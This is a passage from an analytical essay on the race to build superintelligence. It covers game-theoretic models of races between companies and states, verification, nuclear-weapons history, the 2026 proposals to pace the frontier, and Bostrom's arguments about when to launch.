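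The causal answer is oddly fragile here. If she had started out more than one-third likely to abstain, she would have had to give the others' restraint a probability above 10 per cent, and abstaining would have come out ahead on the causal theory too, since her own restraint might then be the last piece needed. So a causal theorist who trusts herself to hold back can have a reason to hold back. (Governments in an arms race have a similar problem.)

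This is easy to overstate. Vassend's point about the small founder applies again. Once she has noticed which considerations move her, her act may give her little further evidence about anyone else. If she announces her decision, it may causally influence the others, and both theories count that influence. The companies also differ in wealth, ownership and outlook, so 30 per cent may be too high.

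Founders' decisions to start AI companies have been correlated before, though. Some of OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 because they didn't want Google to control advanced AI. In 2021 a group who wanted more emphasis on safety left OpenAI and started Anthropic. A founder who is persuaded that careful people should be at the frontier ought to expect other founders to be persuaded too, each believing that they are the careful ones. The race then becomes more crowded, like the field that grew from two to five.

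### Better us than others

The founders of Anthropic are in George's position on a much larger scale. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls the company's work on a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the document argues, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. This argument can justify building powerful AI only if its arrival is inevitable.

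Amodei's November 2026 version puts more weight on influencing other companies. He believes that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy its published safety methods, and they have to match its practices if they want the same recruits. He says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices decided it. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He denies that the idea is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

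This mechanism depends on recruits being scarce, because a company with a hundred equally good applicants doesn't need to care why one of them went elsewhere. But if recruits are that scarce, their refusal to work on frontier AI at all would slow it down noticeably. So Anthropic, like Mechanize's recruiters, can't claim both that its employees are valuable and that it would be futile for them to stay away.

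Amodei also acknowledges that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He adds in a note that it still works, less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. A company might therefore get much of the influence with less of the acceleration by staying a little behind, though it may then find it harder to attract recruits.

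On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that the company uses a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

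Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the Center's more detailed charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the first charge. He takes self-improving AI to be the core of the business plan and says the company claims it will lose to rivals without it. The record on legislation is more mixed. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that Anthropic publicly opposed a strict Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and later endorsed a much weaker one. However, after legislators amended SB 1047, the company wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

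Glover thought that a scientist who took the weapons job for subtle reasons would lose much of his power to campaign against such work, because most people would see him as a hypocrite. Something similar has happened to Anthropic, whose critics now cite its own warnings about AI in their main complaint against it.

The statement and Amodei's argument can both be correct, because the signatories compare Anthropic with its own warnings and promises, while Amodei compares a world that contains Anthropic with one that doesn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still not good enough. The thousand signatures also can't all be counted as support for closing the company, because the signatories want different things. Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years to slow AI down, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded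 a movement to speed it up.

### What would settle the dispute

Suppose one of the five developers is careful. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if it builds superintelligence first and 30 per cent if any of the others does. With the careful developer in the race, the overall chance is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 per cent. Without it, the chance is 30 per cent, so on these made-up numbers it should stay.

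That comparison omits the delay that leaving would cause. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that two years would halve it, from 30 per cent to 15, a fall of 7.5 percentage points a year. If rivals absorb nothing, leaving would add nearly six months and lower the risk by 3.5 points. The comparison also omits the careful developer's influence on the others, which could be good or bad.

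| Assumption | Chance of disaster if it stays | Chance if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No influence on rivals, and delay is useless | 26% | 30% |
| Delay is useful, and rivals absorb nothing | 26% | 26.5% |
| Delay is useful, and rivals absorb half | 26% | 28.5% |
| Its example makes rivals safer (27% instead of 30%) | 23.6% | 30% |
| Its competition makes rivals more reckless (36% instead of 30%) | 30.8% | 30% |

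The careful developer's influence on its rivals matters a great deal, because they are four times as likely to get there first. If delay is useless, the developer does more harm than good when its presence raises the risk from each rival above 35 per cent, however careful it is itself. If delay is useful and rivals absorb nothing, a very slight increase in their recklessness is enough to make leaving the better choice.

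If Anthropic closed, much of its staff and computing would probably go to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the comparison that matters is with those two companies. Anthropic came top of the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. But OpenAI beat Anthropic in the index's category for assessing risks, so the gap that matters is smaller than the one between a C+ and an F. The index grades policies and disclosures, which may be a poor guide to who would handle a superintelligence well. Mistral also told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models openly (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

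The evidence on influence so far is discouraging for Amodei. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models and all reversed course between 2024 and 2026. If such bans are a sign of care, a race to the top would predict the opposite, though military work isn't necessarily reckless. A fairer test began in September, when Anthropic committed, without waiting for anyone else, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same within a year or so, and say that losing recruits or customers was part of the reason, Amodei's mechanism will have worked at least once. If they do it only because a law requires it, the change will be due to the law, although Anthropic may have helped to pass it.

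One participant can also change how fast the field moves. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about, and by Amodei's own account, Anthropic speeds up the field most when it is winning. To estimate the size of this effect, it would help to know whether rivals released models earlier than planned or raised their budgets after each Anthropic release. The companies' internal planning documents would show this better than any public statement, and embedded evaluators might be able to read them.

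The last fact is what the company would do if the bet went wrong. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of share will let the founders largely control the company for as long as they stay, so they could probably stop even if other shareholders objected. But he concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and it has already withdrawn its commitments to pause unilaterally. A promise to stop would be worth more if the company said in advance which test results would make it stop and let outsiders check the results.

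## Deciding when rivals act on the same belief

A company that promises to stop if things go wrong still has to guess what its rivals would do next, and its rivals have to make the same guess about it. Governments are in the same position. If each side races because it expects the other to, both expectations come true, even if both sides would have preferred that neither race. A prediction that the race is inevitable may therefore come true only because enough people believe it.

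### How fear of a race starts one

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, and neither can see the other's choice until it is too late to respond. The table shows how much one government values each outcome. The other's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 4 |

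Each government does best if both hold back. Racing alone brings power but risks losing control of the machine, so it is worth only 7. If both race, they cut corners and get 4 each. A government that holds back while its rival races is at the rival's mercy and gets 0.

Let *p* be the government's credence that its rival will race. Holding back is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*, or 10 − 10*p*. Racing is worth 7 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p*, or 7 − 3*p*. Holding back is better as long as *p* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At 30 per cent, holding back is worth 7 and racing is worth 6.1. At 60 per cent, holding back is worth 4 and racing is worth 5.2. The better choice changes with the government's opinion of its rival, even though the government's goals stay the same.

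This game is a trust dilemma. It has two *Nash equilibria*, combinations of choices where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. In one, both sides hold back, and in the other, both race. If the two governments always share the same *p*, the response function f(*p*) jumps from 0 to 1 at 3/7, so they would be right whether they were certain of peace or certain of a race.

A race can start even if hardly anyone wants one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival is a fanatic who would race in any case. Otherwise it is an ordinary government that races only if someone has convinced it that a race is inevitable, and *x* is the probability that someone has. The probability that the rival races is then *p* = 0.2 + 0.8*x*, which exceeds 3/7 once *x* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. So speeches about an inevitable race can start one without convincing most ordinary governments,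 as long as each government thinks there is a 3 in 10 chance that the speeches have convinced the other. Amodei's complaint that belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling applies much better to belief in an inevitable race.

### Seven or twelve

If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 7, and everything else stays the same, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*. Racing is now worth 12 − 8*p*, which is more than 10 − 10*p* whatever *p* is. Even a government that trusts its rival completely will race, because it gets 12 by racing and only 10 by holding back. Both governments therefore race and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back.

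A pessimist can correctly predict a race in either game. But in the trust dilemma the race depends on suspicion, so anything that makes each side confident of the other's restraint will end it. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless and may even make racing more tempting, so somebody has to make racing less rewarding, for example by punishing it. The claim that the race is inevitable doesn't help a government choose between these approaches, so the dispute over whether the number is 7 or 12 matters more.

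Much of that dispute is about how dangerous superintelligence is to whoever builds it. Suppose winning safely is worth 15 and losing control is worth −25. If a lone racer has a 20 per cent chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 25 = 7. If the chance is 7.5 per cent, it is worth 12. The break-even point is 12.5 per cent. Two governments with the same ambitions could therefore be playing different games because one listens to scientists who are more worried. If either government puts the danger below 12.5 per cent, it will race, and the other will race in response. Sharing convincing evidence of the danger with a rival may encourage restraint more than any expression of goodwill would.

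### Models that take the race for granted

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

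Suppose skill varies evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ, and none of the *n* teams knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its care by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also takes on an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the expected gain equals the expected loss, which leaves care at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full care if μ/(*en*) is above 1.

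With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take full care and the chance falls to zero. More surprisingly, under full enmity the two-team figure rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own skill, or if every team learns everyone's, because teams that know they are weak take more risks, as do leaders that know a rival is close behind.

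Every team in this model has to race, and there are no inspectors to confirm that anyone is keeping to an agreement. So we can use the model to study how reckless a race would be, but not as evidence that a race is inevitable.

Tan (2026) reaches a bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He considers two players, each deciding whether to be first to launch an artificial general intelligence. Let π be the chance that the launch is safe, V the prize, D the damage from a disaster and I the cost of launching. If the winner takes everything, going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I and going second is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected damage is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect which option is worth more to a player.

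Suppose the prize is 100, the chance of safety is 80 per cent, the damage is 1,000 and the cost is 10. Going first is then worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and going second is worth −200, so going first is better by 70. Doubling the damage lowers the values to −330 and −400 but leaves the gap at 70. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which players launch even though they expect to lose by it. With the original numbers, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. Doubling the damage raises the upper limit to 512.5, so a worse catastrophe makes more launches irrational for the world without preventing any of them.

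The arithmetic is right, but the comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither player launches and each gets 0, which both would prefer to −130 or −200. Tan leaves it out on purpose, because he is modelling a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. He contrasts this with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which players choose before the race begins and a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. His result therefore shows only that shared danger stops deterring players once they are sure their rival will launch, and whether they should be sure of that is what is in dispute.

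Tan also considers players who think they are more careful than their rivals. Going first has extra value to them, equal to the damage a disaster would do multiplied by the difference between their own chance of being safe and their rival's. The more damage they expect, the stronger their reason to hurry. For example, if a developer thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's is 70 per cent likely, damage of 1,000 adds 100 to the value of launching first.

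### Models in which states can hold back

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) share the beliefs of those who favor a race to superintelligence but conclude that states should not race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments care above all about survival. But a superintelligence that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. A nuclear-armed rival that expected another country to build one might attack first. And the few people who controlled it could seize power at home, so winning the race might end American democracy, which the victory was meant to protect.

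Their illustrative numbers give 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back against a racer. With these values, a government should hold back unless it is more than 8/9 (about 89 per cent) sure that its rival will race. This high threshold depends on racing alone being worth only 2.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how easily the decision can change. An American government close to building superintelligence thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. So it goes ahead, and would hold back only if its estimate for China fell below 10 per cent.

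In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma they think advocates of racing have in mind. Each side gets a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back while the other races. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because a race makes war and loss of control more likely. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. Spies can steal a model, competitors can train their own models on its answers, and a frightened rival can sabotage a data centre.

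Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on their own numbers it is still weakly dominant. If the rival holds back, both choices are now worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. A government that sees any chance of its rival racing should therefore race. Lowering the value of racing alone to 2.5 would make restraint the best choice when the chance that the rival races is below a third. Their argument needs a further cut like this, and they could probably defend it, since they say that readers shouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers and think extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival.

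They are more persuasive when they argue that a rival's choice isn't fixed. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, which may make the policy a self-fulfilling prophecy. They take no position on what a government should do if it were certain its rival would race no matter what, because they don't think any government is in that situation.

In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one set of equations produces several of these games. Two states each choose whether to race or to pause. A racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses develops more slowly but safely, and may still win. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how much uncertainty there is about the technology. Four strategic worlds can follow:

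- In *safe harmony*, both states find it best to pause.
- In *trust*, each will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it doesn't.
- In *preemption*, both race.
- In *subversion*, the leader pauses and the state behind it races, hoping to overtake.

If the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the scale used), the model's formulas give preemption when the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in the world of trust, and above 8.9 both pause. With uncertainty at 0.2, those boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A government confident of success is therefore more likely to race, which suggests that loud predictions of imminent superintelligence are dangerous in themselves.

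But although Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, somebody always builds it in their formulas. The formulas instead vary how reliably a head start or a sprint decides the winner. So the model shows that governments race more when they are sure that *racing would win*. Someone could be certain that superintelligence is coming and still think a sprint would make little difference to who gets it first. On this model, that certainty gives them no extra reason to race.

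Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. The states choose only once, they are the only two players, and each acts as a single rational agent, although real leaders face elections and lobbying. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, polls and new safety institutes. Little of this evidence is Chinese, so it supports the claim better for one state than for both.

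### What verification would change

Verification plays a small part in this literature, though much depends on it. Armstrong and colleagues do not include inspectors in their model, and Roussel and colleagues mention checking compliance only in a footnote. Katzke and Futerman discuss verification at length but leave it out of their payoffs.

It isn't hard to add to the first table. Let *d* be the chance that a government catches a cheating rival early enough to join the race on equal terms, after which both get 4. Holding back against a racer is then worth 4*d* instead of 0, and racing against a restrained rival is worth 7 − 3*d* instead of 7. In the prisoner's dilemma, the 12 becomes 12 − 8*d*. Restraint is best while the credence that the rival races is below these levels:

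| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Racing alone worth 7 | Racing alone worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | Never best |
| 25% | 56% | Never best |
| 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 90% | 93% | 93% |

Once *d* passes 25 per cent, cheating is worth less than 10 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. By 90 per cent, it hardly matters which game the governments started in. So Katzke and Futerman are right that inspections don't have to be perfect, even if racing alone is far more attractive than they assume.

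It is less clear whether inspections can reach even 50 per cent. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres visible to satellites, and that informers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could detect what satellites miss. But an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think explains why arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable because a superintelligence project would stand apart from the ordinary economy. That separation looks doubtful now that the companies automating AI research also sell AI to everyone else, probably from some of the same data centres.

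Timing is another difficulty. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race in its early years, when it shows that neither side is close to success, but near the end it could do the opposite. A government that learns its rival is months from success may launch its own unsafe system in desperation. He suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize, which in the example above would have to be about 49 per cent. But a winner strong enough to dominate the world could refuse to hand it over, so the guarantee would need protection that the winner couldn't remove.

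The result about skill in Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that telling rivals exactly how capable each other's systems are may frighten them into cutting corners. Another precaution, then, would be for inspectors to report whether a country has broken the agreed limits rather than how good its researchers are.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, which soon dropped out. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter, and the refugee scientists behind the letter knew how good Germany's physicists were. If Hitler alone had the bomb, the result would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified a race.

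But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an all-out effort, and work continued only on a small scale. By November 1944, when American investigators in Strasbourg found papers indicating that Germany had no bomb, the United States had built whole towns to make one.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, joined the project only because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter a German one. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls asking to go home when he learned, late in 1944, that the Germans had given up on building theirs. He left that Christmas, and seems to have been the only scientist who left on moral grounds. When he asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was that they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it could save American lives in the war against Japan, and others worried about their careers.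 The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

In a trust dilemma, a government racing only out of fear should stop when it learns that the fear was mistaken. Rotblat stopped, but the project continued because it had acquired other purposes. He remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran it, saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. This history supports the view that races start from exaggerated fears, but it is evidence against expecting good intelligence to end them. AI companies already have another purpose, since they would want to sell their products even without competition from China.

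### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American officials began to debate whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. The government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed asking other countries to join the United States in promising not to build one, and argued that the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the promise. President Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950. By the usual account, he asked at the last meeting whether the Russians could build one, and when the officials there said yes, he said there was no choice.

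Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb from 1948 and later became a dissident, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. In his *Memoirs* (1990), he wrote that Stalin and his circle already understood the weapon's potential and would have gone ahead regardless, taking an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness. His evidence puts *p* close to 1. He wasn't present when Stalin made his decisions, but he knew the programme from the inside and had no reason to flatter the regime.

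In *The Advisors* (1976), the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if the United States had delayed its hydrogen bomb. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later. York supposed that the Americans had instead begun a serious programme only after a smaller Soviet test in August 1953. He concluded that even on pessimistic assumptions, the two countries would have had true hydrogen bombs at about the same time, and that America's much larger stock of ordinary atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime.

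Sakharov and York can both be right, because Sakharov is describing how likely the rival was to race and York is describing what restraint was worth if it did. The first table put that value at 0, but if York is right, it was close to the value of racing from the start, say 3.5 compared with 4. Restraint would then have been the better choice as long as *p* was below 6/7, or about 86 per cent. With Sakharov's estimate, racing is still slightly better, but America would have risked very little by trying Fermi and Rabi's proposal first. However, York had the benefit of hindsight. In January 1950 nobody knew how to make a true hydrogen bomb work, so nobody could know how quickly a late starter would catch up.

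How much a country would lose by waiting is also uncertain for AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's points about theft and imitation suggest that a country could fall a little behind and recover. But if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, a delay of a few months could leave it permanently behind. That is a reason to try restraint early, while misjudging the rival would do little harm.

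### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. It later reached 1,171 signatures, up from the early count in Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

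The letter is good evidence that many people inside the race would prefer a slower one. But players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, so the letter can't show which game the companies are in. That depends on what each company would do if it were confident that the others had slowed down. The signatories also signed as individuals, and their employers may want something different.

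The letter may still lower *p*. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who privately wants to slow down may assume that rivals don't, and seeing the rivals' chief scientists among the signatories gives that researcher a reason to doubt the assumption.

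Amodei turned the idea into a three-step plan in September. First, every leading company would host outside evaluators, as Anthropic committed to doing, similar to how some banks have supervisors on the premises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Then democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He sees the evaluators as key to verifying any promise, which fits the role that the calculation above suggests for verification. He also admits that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

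In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would add compulsory risk assessments, testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such a law could help even if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a large enough penalty makes cheating unprofitable. It could bind every company under American jurisdiction, so none would have to trust the others. If American companies will race unless somebody coordinates them, whether they race seems to depend on what Congress does.

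David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since an established company can afford audits that might bankrupt a small competitor. Karpf, a critic of the industry, also objects to letting it regulate itself, but he concludes that governments should regulate it. Neither objection shows that a slowdown can't work. Sacks's matters more in practice, because Amodei's plan needs support from the administration that Sacks advises.

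It isn't clear how much of a race between countries there is to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China doesn't yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that it is. It also points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd for a government in an all-out race. But Roussel and colleagues note that critics of a moratorium cite Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. An American official could hardly ignore that plan, even though it is one company's and not a national programme.

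The two governments have at least begun to talk. Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in November, and that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either side builds or let either side check what the other is building.

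Amodei wants to seek an agreement with China while keeping the controls on chip exports, but doing both may be difficult. Roussel and colleagues model a case with low uncertainty and a winner that takes everything, in which the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides raced. The leader pauses and the follower races when the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win. The controls may keep America far enough ahead to slow down safely, and they limit how fast China can race. But they also leave China as the follower, with more to gain from breaking an agreement, so Beijing would probably want something in return, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits.

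Even a successful agreement might not last for ever. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, where inspectors would have little chance of finding it. It suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if limits on AI fail, because whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. A treaty based on counting data centres could therefore delay superintelligence for some years but not permanently prevent it, and the treaty's value would depend on what people did in that time.

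## Choosing between hastening, abstaining and steering

If superintelligence is coming whether or not anyone signs a treaty, its arrival counts equally for every option and drops out of the comparison. The options can still differ in when it arrives, what form it takes, and what they demand of the person choosing. Suppose an act brings the outcome forward by *y* years and changes the chance of a good form by Δ. Its value is then

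*y* × T + Δ × G − *c*,

where T is the value of having the outcome a year sooner, G is the gap in value between a good form and a bad one, and *c* is the cost to the person acting. For an act that causes delay, *y* is negative.

Strict duties don't belong in this sum, because they rule out an option regardless of its value. A doctor who has promised not to experiment on patients without their consent must keep that promise however large T is.

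If T is 1, G is 1,000 and we ignore *c*, hastening by a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the good form by less than 0.1 percentage points. A developer who saves a year by skipping tests, and so lowers that chance by 0.2 points, gains one unit but loses two. People who disagree about hastening usually disagree about the ratio of T to G, or about how much the extra speed reduces safety.

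### The case for hastening

Barnett and colleagues argue for speed by pointing to cures and abundance, but don't estimate how much risk these would justify. Bostrom estimates this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette because people who don't play Russian roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

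His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone then died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400 years left. If launching it now had a probability *x* of killing everybody, the expected remaining life would be (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

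That compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Beyond that point, another year of ordinary deaths costs more life than another year of research saves. His formula gives these delays:

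| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% | Risk at launch after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | – |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow research makes waiting nearly useless, and very fast research soon finishes the job, so the longest delays come in between.

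The model probably overstates the rate at which people would die during a delay. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, because people have about 40 years left to live. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, if risk fell by 10 per cent a year, the formula would imply waiting until the risk was about 6 per cent instead of 19 per cent. The lower rate is most accurate for short delays, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

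Hastening AI by a year justifies at most about 2.4 percentage points of extinction risk at Bostrom's death rate, and about 0.7 points at the actual rate. Both break-even figures are far above 0.1 points because Bostrom counts only people alive now. If future generations count too, and a good future could last a million years, reaching it a year sooner adds roughly a millionth to its value, and the break-even falls to 0.0001 points. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Differential technological development*, makes a similar point about progress in general. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the following century much more pleasant, but afterwards the same things would have happened 100 years sooner.

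Bostrom knows that his conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future people. In a discussion under the version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* he posted online, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that leaving them out is the correct stance. So his paper shows that people might accept a surprisingly large risk for their own sake, but not that they should.

His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. So he would often hurry to reach AGI, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with hurrying. They argue that faster development leaves less time to finish safety research before AI reaches each level of capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that AI may speed up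 capability research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure, and that institutions may not speed up at all.

Even if Bostrom is right about when research is most productive, he could be wrong to recommend speed. His plan requires the leading developer to pause when the prize is closest and rivals are, by his own estimate, only a few months behind, so hurrying makes sense only if that pause is credible.

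### Who bears the risk

A heart patient chooses surgery and takes the risk alone, whereas a few people building superintelligence would impose its risks on eight billion people, many of whom would refuse.

People also have different interests in when to launch. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, then by Bostrom's formula an 80-year-old with eight years left would want to launch once the risk fell to 54 per cent, while a 20-year-old with sixty years left would wait until it fell to 13 per cent. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict, and notes that the sick and the poor also have less to lose from an early launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worse off therefore favours an earlier date.

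That argument assumes the poor would get the treatments. Bostrom leaves aside how the benefits would be divided between countries, but his conclusion depends heavily on it. A poor person who bears the full risk of extinction and gets the treatments thirty years late has little reason to want superintelligence sooner. Someone who wants to hasten it for the sake of the poor should therefore explain how the treatments will reach them.

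### Does delay cause a bigger jump later?

Supporters of speed often argue that a pause in frontier AI development would only cause trouble later. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance suddenly when development resumed. This unused potential is called an *overhang*. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that people would also miss the chance to get used to weaker systems.

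*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), estimates the effect in a model of the 18 months between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. The model uses a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever developers do, so a developer that stops for a year restarts with four times as much.

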